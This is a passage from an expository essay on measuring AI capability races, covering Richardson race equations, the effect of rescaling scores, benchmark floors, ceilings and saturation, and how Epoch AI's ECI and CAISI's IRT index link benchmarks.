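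One important property of a race does survive relabelling. Near an equilibrium, the growth or decay of small disturbances depends on two numbers called eigenvalues. For Richardson's equations they are

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

Disturbances die out if both eigenvalues are negative, and at least one kind of disturbance grows if either is positive. The eigenvalues are −0.2 and −0.6 per year in the mild race, and 0.1 and −0.9 per year in the sharp race. In the sharp race, the positive eigenvalue applies to disturbances that raise both sides together and the negative one to the gap between them, so the gap closed while both levels kept growing.

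The formula contains a, b and the product kl, so separate affine changes leave the eigenvalues alone. Smooth changes with a non-zero slope do too, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. Bending the scale adds one correction. On the original scale, the effect of A's own level on A's rate is −a. On the new scale it is

−a + (f″/f′) × dx/dt

where f″ measures how fast the slope of f changes. At an equilibrium dx/dt is zero, so the correction disappears.

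Away from equilibrium it can be large. For the exponential scale, f″/f′ is 1, so at the start of the mild race the effect is −0.4 + 2 = 1.6. A's own level then appears to speed A up strongly, whereas on the original scale it slowed A down.

That is a serious limitation for AI, where both sides keep improving and there is no sign of an equilibrium. The table below shows A's capability in the sharp race on three scales. The order of the levels is the same on all three.

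| Years elapsed | x | ln(x + 20) | 100x/(x + 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.18 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 3.76 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 50.7 | 4.26 | 71.7 |
| 20 | 172.1 | 5.26 | 89.6 |

On the first scale, A's progress accelerates from about 5.6 units a year between years 5 and 10 to about 12.1 a year over the following decade. On the logarithmic scale, it is steady at 0.10 a year in both periods. On the last scale, which has a maximum of 100, it slows from 3.7 points a year to 1.8.

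An analyst who saw only the last column could reasonably conclude that the race was settling down. The distance from 100 eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per year, so a fitted model would show a stable equilibrium at 100 with an eigenvalue of −0.1, whereas the original race has an eigenvalue of +0.1. The result about eigenvalues still holds, because a score of 100 corresponds to infinite x and the equilibrium exists only because the scale has a maximum.

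### Gaps, crossings and lags

Some statements about two rivals depend only on the order of their capability scores. If A is ahead of B on a shared scale, or B overtakes A in March, that remains true under any transformation of the scale that preserves order.

The size of the gap is different. Suppose A goes from 100 to 110 in a year while B goes from 90 to 102. Now relabel both with exp(0.1x):

| | A | B | Gap |
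|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, start | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Original scale, a year later | 110 | 102 | 8 |
| exp(0.1x), start | 22,026 | 8,103 | 13,923 |
| exp(0.1x), a year later | 59,874 | 26,903 | 32,971 |

The gap between A and B narrows by a fifth on the original scale but more than doubles on the exponential scale, and real US and Chinese results can show the same reversal. The ratio of A to B on the exponential scale falls from 2.72 to 2.23, so B is catching up by that measure even though the difference is growing.

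The gap narrows when B gains more than A, but only B covered the range from 90 to 100, and only A covered the range from 102 to 110. We can make A's gain the larger one by stretching the upper range enough, or B's by stretching the lower range. This works whenever both sides advance and the leader stays ahead, so ordinal data can never show that the gap is closing in such a race. They can show it if the leader stands still while the follower improves, because the new gap then lies entirely inside the old one.

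A lag is a safer way to describe how far behind B is. Suppose A has been improving at a steady 10 points a year for some time. At the start B had 90 points, which A had reached 12 months earlier. At the end B had 102, which A had reached a little under 10 months earlier. Relabelling the scale can't change these lags, because A passed each level on the same date whatever number we attach to it.

How much a lag matters depends partly on how fast the leader is improving. Being six months behind may be no practical disadvantage if the leader has barely improved in that time, but it could be decisive if the leader is improving quickly.

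### The same problem in school test scores

Economists have encountered this problem with real test scores. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that the gap in reading scores between black and white American children was modest when they started kindergarten and widened sharply once they were in school. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, asked whether the gap would still widen if the scores were assigned different numbers.

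An imaginary test covers three skills that pupils learn in order. Of two black pupils, one has mastered no skills and the other has mastered the first two. Of two white pupils, one has mastered the first skill and the other has mastered the first two. With one point per skill, the white pupils lead by half a point on average, or about 0.6 standard deviations. A year later every pupil has learned exactly one more skill, and the gap in points is the same. But the skills might not be equally valuable. If the second skill is worth almost nothing compared with the others, the gap falls over the year from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If only the second skill is worth much, the gap grows from zero to 1.15 standard deviations.

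Bond and Lang then used two large American datasets. One had reading scores from the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT) for about 2,800 children in each grade, and the other, the ECLS-K, followed 11,414 children who started kindergarten in 1998. For each grade, they divided the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. They searched by computer for order-preserving relabellings that made this gap grow as little or as much as possible between kindergarten and third grade. They also searched for ones that strengthened the correlation between earlier and later tests, reasoning that a good scale should help predict later performance.

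| Test and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| PIAT, original | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| PIAT, best correlation | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ECLS-K, original | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K, best correlation | 0.47 | 0.73 |

On the PIAT, the gap more than doubles or almost vanishes depending on the scale. The ECLS-K results are less extreme, since the gap grows on every scale in the table, by 0.05 to 0.64 standard deviations. When Bond and Lang held the children's ranks fixed and changed only the spacing of the scores from one grade to the next, the ECLS-K gap still grew by 0.09 to 0.13.

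The extreme PIAT scales the computer found are close to staircases, with almost no difference between scores on the same step and a large jump to the next. An obvious objection is that such scales are absurd, but Bond and Lang reply that tests with pass marks work in much the same way. Even the PIAT scale with the best correlation, which only modestly adjusts the original, turns a large increase into a small decrease. That last result is weakened because about 18% of the third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner, so the kindergarten data couldn't guide the spacing of their scores.

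About 95% of the ECLS-K children began kindergarten with scores below the lowest score in third grade, so the search could stretch the low and high ends of the scale almost independently. AI developers are in a similar position, since today's leading models score far above those of a few years ago.

Bond and Lang report that reactions from experts in educational measurement were divided between "that is deeply disturbing" and "that cannot be important". None of the experts they corresponded with claimed that test scores were on an interval scale.

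One possible remedy is to tie scores to something outside the test. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each score with the average amount of education eventually completed by children with that score in that grade. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school. An AI researcher could similarly tie benchmark results to revenue or to the amount of work an AI model completes. But the scale would then depend on the outcome chosen. In their earlier paper, Bond and Lang warned that a scale tied to wages would differ from one tied to the logarithm of wages, and a scale tied to revenue would likewise differ from one tied to its logarithm.

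When we compare group averages, even who is ahead can depend on the scale. Bond and Lang cite Bruce Spencer's 1983 observation that we can strictly rank two groups only if their cumulative distributions do not cross. Suppose country A has two AI models that score 50 and 110, and country B has two that both score 78. A leads on average, by 80 to 78. Taking the square root of each score keeps all the models in the same order, but B then leads by 8.83 to 8.78. If we define a country's capability as the score of its best model, A leads on both scales.

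The table below lists common claims about AI races and the weakest type of scale that supports each. The last column shows whether the two sides have to share that scale. "A" and "B" stand for single values, such as the score of each side's best model, not averages.

| Claim | Weakest scale | Shared by both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| A is still improving | Ordinal | No |
| A is ahead of B, or B overtook A on a certain date | Ordinal | Yes |
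| B is eight months behind A | Ordinal | Yes |
| Small disturbances near an equilibrium die out | Ordinal, if relabelling is smooth with a non-zero slope there | No |
| A's progress is accelerating | Interval | No |
| The gap is closing while both sides improve | Interval | Yes |
| Richardson's linear equations hold, with ab greater than kl | Interval | No |
| A reacts more strongly than B (k is greater than l) | Interval | Yes, at least the unit |
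| A has a positive grievance term | Ratio, unless a = k | No |
| A's capability grew by 10% | Ratio | No |
| A is twice as capable as B | Ratio | Yes |

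## Floors, ceilings and saturation in raw benchmark scores

A percentage score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, however weak or strong the AI model is. Near either limit, the same difference in ability therefore produces a smaller difference in score, even on a test with no faulty questions.

### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the squeeze with a logistic curve, which is also the formula behind the ECI:

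S = σ(α(C − D))

Here S is the score as a fraction, C is the AI model's capability and D is the difficulty of the test. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large when the tasks are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability. Ho and colleagues chose this shape because scores tend to follow a roughly S-shaped curve as time passes and computing power grows.

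Suppose capability grows at a steady rate c. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the score changes at the rate

S′ = αcS(1 − S)

The factor S(1 − S) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, but about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same progress therefore moves the score about 25 times as fast at 50% as at either of those extremes. A developer that improves steadily seems to start slowly, speed up and then stall.

Now let two rivals improve at the same steady pace, with α and c both equal to 1 and B always exactly one year behind A:

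| Year | A's score (%) | B's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 73.1 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 88.1 | 73.1 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 95.3 | 88.1 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 2.9 |

The distance between A and B never changed, but anyone following the scores would conclude that A pulled away for three years and that B later caught up.

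A modeller who fits Richardson's equations to these scores will find fatigue and grievance effects that don't exist. Near the top of the test, S′ is roughly αc(1 − S) = αc − αcS. This has the same form as Richardson's g − ax, with the grievance term g and the fatigue coefficient a both equal to αc. A side that improves faster will therefore appear to have stronger fatigue.

Near the bottom of the scale, S′ is roughly αcS, so growth seems to increase with the score itself. The modeller could also attribute the growth to the rival. B's score there is about 0.37 times A's, so a growth rate equal to A's own score is also about 2.7 times B's score, which looks like a strong reaction to B even though neither side in this example reacts to anything.

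### Converting scores to logits

The usual fix is to replace each score with its logit, ln(S/(1 − S)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the logistic curve the logit equals α(C − D), so steady progress becomes a straight line again. In the table above, A's logit rises from −3 to 4 in equal steps, and B's is always one lower.

Researchers already use this conversion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), for example, models the logit of the best scores attainable at a given model size and date.

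Forecasters who think in percentage points can badly misjudge progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to not having fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. This is roughly true in logits, where going from 2% to 4% is a jump of 0.71, compared with 0.81 for 10% to 20% and 0.20 for 10% to 12%. But treating all doublings as equal only works near the floor, since going from 40% to 80% takes 1.79 logits.

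Converting scores to logits has the drawback of making high scores more sensitive to a single lucky answer. On a test with 100 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.04 logits to a score of 50% but 0.42 logits to a score of 97%, about ten times as much.

Every score also has a sampling error, since another set of similar questions would give a slightly different result. For a score S on n questions, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n). With 100 questions, it falls from 5 percentage points at a score of 50% to 1.7 points at 97%. In logits, the standard error is 1/√(nS(1 − S)), which rises from 0.20 to about 0.59 over the same range. Testers would need about 860 questions to measure a model at 97% as precisely in logits as they can measure one at 50% with 100 questions.

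At 100% the logit is infinite, and the score shows only that the model is too good for the test. To avoid relying on extreme scores, Epoch AI calculates its indices for particular subjects, such as mathematics, only for AI models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that subject.

### Two AI models on eight tests

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The last column below gives the gaps between their scores in logits.

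| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics contest) | 100% | 97% | 3 | Infinite |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 99% | 96% | 3 | 1.42 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 0.28 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 0.40 |
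| PortBench (porting software to another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 1.51 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 | 1.65 |

A modeller would start a race equation with the two sides at 100 and 97 if they relied on the OTIS-AIME set, but at 78 and 44 if they relied on PortBench.

Converting the scores to logits reconciles some of these results. The 3-point gap on the SMT contest and the 34-point gap on PortBench are about equally large in logits. But the SMT figure is imprecise, because CAISI rounds scores to whole percentages and a score reported as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%. With rounding alone, the SMT gap could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.2 logits.

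The conversion doesn't explain why the gap between the two AI models is 0.40 logits on SWE-bench Verified but 1.51 on PortBench, when both test software engineering. The tests may have different slopes, so that the same difference in capability produces a different gap in logits. The models may have different strengths, or one may have been trained on more of the public test. SWE-bench Verified may also have a ceiling well below 100%.

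### Guessing and faulty questions

Ho and colleagues mention two reasons why a score might not run from 0% to 100%. Random guessing gets about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and errors in a test can keep even a perfect model from full marks. With a floor f and a ceiling u, the curve becomes

S = f + (u − f)σ(α(C − D))

and the quantity that grows steadily with capability is ln((S − f)/(u − S)) instead of the ordinary logit.

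GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing alone scores 25% on average. After correcting for guessing, a rise from 30% to 40% means the share of questions the model can actually answer has tripled, from about 7% to 20%, although the raw score has risen by only a third. Scores near the floor are also hard to tell from luck, because pure guessing on the test's 198 questions would score between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time.

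Test designers can largely remove the floor by asking for answers that are hard to guess. The answers to FrontierMath's very difficult mathematics problems are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, so random guessing scores about 0% (Epoch AI, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025).

Ceilings are harder to remove because they come from faulty questions that nobody wrote on purpose. In SWE-bench Verified, AI models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and automated tests check the fixes. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the AI models or the remaining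 problems caused the slowdown.

At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was that the automated tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

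That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If all of them were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The true ceiling is probably higher, since some were only very difficult. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by material it had seen in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% errors, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%.

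The choice of ceiling makes a large difference:

| Assumed ceiling | Rise from 74.9% to 80.9% (logits) | CAISI's gap of 81% to 74% (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 83.6% | 1.25 | 1.40 |

With the lowest ceiling, progress during the supposed slowdown is more than three times as large as with the ordinary logit, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost as large as on PortBench. A fault in the test could easily produce both patterns, though this doesn't show that the ceiling is the real explanation.

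Ceilings estimated from the scores themselves can be wrong. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to the best scores over time on five benchmarks. The estimated ceilings were 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and 104% for HumanEval, which is above the maximum possible score. Straight lines fitted the other two benchmarks better. The GPQA estimate was based on eight data points, and less than three weeks later CAISI published a score of 96% for GPT-5.5. A modeller using the 92% ceiling would then have had to take the logarithm of a negative number.

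### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models are also indistinguishable but still far from the maximum. Because the true maximum is rarely known, they use the best score so far instead, which makes the two conditions hard to separate in practice.

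One study calculated a saturation index for each of 60 benchmarks. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It equals 1 when the top five models have the same score. The study counted saturation as high when the index was at least 0.7, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine benchmarks met this threshold.

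Of the 60 benchmarks, 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which they did to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is 0.86 by their method but 0.05 with the full number of questions. Across all 60 benchmarks, the two methods gave much the same order, but put only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same one of five categories. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, which follows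 partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Simpler measures also suggest that benchmarks saturate quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts 27 benchmarks on which some AI model had reached 80% and 25 on which none had. Nearly all those released before 2025 were in the first group. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI, the best scores rose by 30 percentage points in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

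GPQA Diamond is no longer useful for comparing the leading models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the top three scores as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% on 1 September 2026, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models. First and third place are about one and a half questions apart, or half a standard error. Artificial Analysis reports a slightly lower score for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting (96.1%) than at the next setting down (96.3%).

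FrontierMath should have taken longer to saturate, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. The scores below come from Todd, Epoch AI's October 2025 article on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

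| Date | Best score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2.0% (24% counting OpenAI's o3) | −3.9 (−1.2) |
| October 2025 | 29% | −0.9 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

The last two rows come from slightly different versions of the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for errors in 10% as a precaution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

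The errors may have created a low ceiling on scores. In the main part of the benchmark, 128 of 300 problems needed correcting or removing, which left 57% unchanged. In October 2025, Epoch AI had pooled every run of every AI model it had tested and found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run. The match could be a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a problem that contains an error. But Epoch AI guessed at the time that those models would together never solve more than 70% of the problems, however often it ran them, and some of the problems they couldn't solve may have had wrong answers in the key.

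If the old ceiling was 57%, the score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 would correspond to about 71% on an error-free test. The rise to 94% would then be 1.9 logits instead of 3.1. Progress was fast either way, but its measured speed depends on how many of the errors affected scores.

### Replacing a worn-out test

Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's announcements. The change matters little for an ordinal claim, such as who is ahead. But in a race equation that uses the raw scores, every side would seem to have improved sharply in June 2026 without building anything.

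Changes in how testers run a benchmark can have the same effect. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds results back to it. Scores improved significantly, so Epoch AI re-ran key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

Switching to a new test causes a bigger break in the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which uses different problems. In CAISI's results, switching from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench widens the American lead from 7 points to 34, even though the two AI models are the same. In mathematics, the newest successor is a different kind of exam. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

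It is unreliable to join two tests by shifting one set of scores until the two agree for an AI model that has taken both. In scores published by Epoch AI, GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder contest set. To join the two series at GPT-4, we would have to add 7.0 logits to every contest score. GPT-4o mini got almost the same result on GSM8K, 91%, but 7% on the contest, so joining the series there would require a shift of only 4.9 logits. The difference of 2.1 logits is larger than any finite gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's results above.

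Re-running older AI models on the new test doesn't help if the test is too hard for them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 6% and 16% on the contest set, but both scored 0% on FrontierMath. A long series therefore needs several tests of overlapping difficulty, with enough AI models in common to estimate how each test behaves.

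## How capability indices combine many benchmarks

A capability index puts AI models on one scale, even when they have no tests in common. Its makers do this by jointly estimating the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every test. The technique comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

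### The table of scores

Epoch AI builds the ECI from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the table has 59 benchmarks, and 264 models released since the start of 2023 have index values. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards. For older benchmarks such as MMLU, it relies on scores reported by the models' developers. Developers may publish only flattering results, and Epoch AI counts on the other two sources to limit this bias.

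Most cells in the table of AI models and benchmarks are empty. The 2025 version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills 19% of the table, an average of about seven scores per model.

Before combining scores, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0% and, where it knows the benchmark's error rate, the best attainable score counts as 100%. It puts the error rate in the main part of the original FrontierMath at 43%, which gives the 57% ceiling considered earlier. If an AI model has scores on both the original and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one. If a model has several effort settings, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark, so one model's scores can come from different settings.

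### Capability, difficulty and slope

The expected score of AI model m on benchmark b follows the logistic curve introduced earlier:

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Each AI model has one unknown, its capability C_m, and each benchmark has two, its difficulty D_b and slope α_b. The 2025 version therefore had 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) to estimate from its 1,324 scores.

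Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
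| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The last row follows from the equation. Going from 20% to 80% takes 2.77 logits, which is 35 index points at WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 13 at ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. An AI model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see progress as more than twice as fast as someone who followed only WeirdML.

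ARC-AGI also saturates at a lower ECI than WeirdML. At an ECI of 170, the expected score is over 99% on ARC-AGI but about 88% on WeirdML, so WeirdML scores can still distinguish stronger AI models.

Converting scores to logits doesn't remove this difference, since a 10-point rise in ECI corresponds to a gain of 0.8 logits on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. A slope difference this large could account for much of the mismatch between CAISI's two software tests.

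### How old and new tests share a scale

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1. An AI model that scores 88% on it is 2 logits above the midpoint, so its capability is 120 + 2/0.1 = 140. If the same AI model scores 12% on a new test with the same slope, it is 2 logits below the midpoint, so the new test's difficulty is 140 + 2/0.1 = 160. A newer AI model that takes only the new test and gets half the tasks right has a capability of 160, and we can compare it with AI models that took only the old test.

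In practice the slopes are also unknown, so linking two benchmarks requires at least two AI models of different capability, and usually many more because scores are noisy. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which gave conflicting links between a school mathematics test and a contest, show why. GPT-4 did slightly better on the school test but worse on the contest. No pair of positive slopes can reproduce both results, because a single capability scale can't rank each AI model above the other. Part of the difference must be treated as noise, and only results from other AI models can indicate which part.

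Benchmark scores can't determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. For an AI model with a capability of 150, the WeirdML curve uses 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368, which gives an expected score of 59%. If we subtract 100 from every capability and difficulty, divide the results by 10 and multiply the slopes by 10, the calculation becomes 0.8 × (5 − 4.54). This is also 0.368, so the expected score is still 59%.

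Ho and colleagues settled the matter by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now makes the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes average one (as a geometric mean), and then converts the results so that its two anchors land on 130 and 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

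This formula, applied to the 2025 estimates, gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 146.7, GPT-4 125.0 and Anthropic's Claude 2 120.2. Epoch AI's values on 1 September 2026 were 147.1, 126.2 and 119.5, so the relative positions of these older models had hardly changed.

Shifting the zero and changing the unit are the affine changes an interval scale permits. However, the scale has this form because Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve, and that choice doesn't settle whether equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of capability.

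### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values of these parameters. An error of five percentage points therefore counts the same at a score of 50% as at 97%.

The current ECI uses Bayesian statistics instead. Epoch AI starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown and calculates how plausible each value is given the scores. An AI model's ECI is the mean of the resulting distribution, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation ignores release dates, developers and computing power. This is useful for a race model because any trend in a side's ECI comes from its scores, not from an assumption that newer AI is better.

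The Bayesian fit also needs an assumption about how far scores scatter around their expected values. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at 50% but 3.4 points at 97%. Being five points off is then half a standard deviation at 50% and about one and a half at 97%. Each benchmark has its own σ_b, so an erratic benchmark has less influence than a reliable one.

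The beta distribution never produces exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. It includes an AI model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%, but it keeps all the scores of an AI model that qualifies. Ho and colleagues required four scores of any size. Epoch AI's stricter rule excludes AI models about which the table contains little information, but it could also exclude a very strong new one that scores above 90% on almost every benchmark, so Epoch AI needs to keep adding harder benchmarks.

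### CAISI's index of individual tasks

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, applies IRT to individual tasks. In its model, the probability that AI model i solves task j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ_i is the AI model's capability and δ_j the task's difficulty. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model, because each task has a difficulty but no slope of its own.

CAISI doesn't need a slope for each benchmark because the slope largely reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If every task has a difficulty of 0, a rise in capability from 0 to 1 increases the score from 50% to 73%. If half the tasks have a difficulty of −3 and half have 3, the same rise increases the score only from 50% to 55%, because the AI model could already solve nearly all the easy tasks and still can't solve most of the hard ones. Epoch AI uses only the average score, so it gives the second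 benchmark a shallow slope.

Task-level data also make some faulty questions harmless. A task that no AI model can solve gets an extremely high difficulty and has almost no effect on comparisons, whereas it lowers the highest achievable average score. Ambiguous tasks that strong and weak AI models are equally likely to pass cause more trouble, because the one-parameter model still counts every pass as evidence of capability.

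CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also gave equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. If two AI models have attempted the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted share of correct answers always gets the higher θ, regardless of which tasks it solved. The ECI instead gives more weight to steep and reliable benchmarks.

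On CAISI's scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. The 261-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 4.2 times as high, so it should solve about 81% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 solves half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, defines 400 points as a tenfold change in the odds. The two definitions are nearly the same, since 400 points is a ninefold change under the first.

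A CAISI point changes the odds by the same factor on every task because CAISI assumes that all tasks have the same slope. The effect of an ECI point depends on the benchmark.

CAISI's table is also smaller and more uniform. In May 2026, it covered 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, and CAISI used the same software and budgets throughout. CAISI keeps results from earlier benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro in the calculation to connect new AI models with old ones, and it uses the IRT model to fill gaps. For example, CAISI ran only some of the hacking tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and inferred the other results, so the 32% cited earlier is partly an estimate. Scores inferred this way can't be evidence that the IRT model is right.

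### Where the join can fail

Epoch AI describes its work as "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together". Each link between tests adds some error. If each link is typically off by 2 points, independently of the others, a comparison across four links is typically off by 4. The problem is worst where few AI models have scores on both linked tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, describes an internal version at Anthropic that links hundreds of mostly private benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data through a sparse overlap. Its values could drift from the public ones even if each set of scores were perfectly consistent.

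In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tested how much the links matter. Zhu built a separate capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 AI models to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Ten benchmarks linked older and newer models. Each needed at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and enough variation among the later scores. Zhu fitted these ten first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while fitting the other benchmarks.

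Six of the ten benchmarks showed signs of possible contamination. Removing them barely changed the order of the AI models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual fall in log price shrank from 0.75 to 0.35 under one treatment of measurement error and from 0.89 to 0.38 under another. Under a third it shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, a change small enough to be due to chance. The price calculation depends on the distances between AI models, as does a race equation, so a near-perfect rank correlation between two versions of an index is weak evidence that they would give similar results in a race model.

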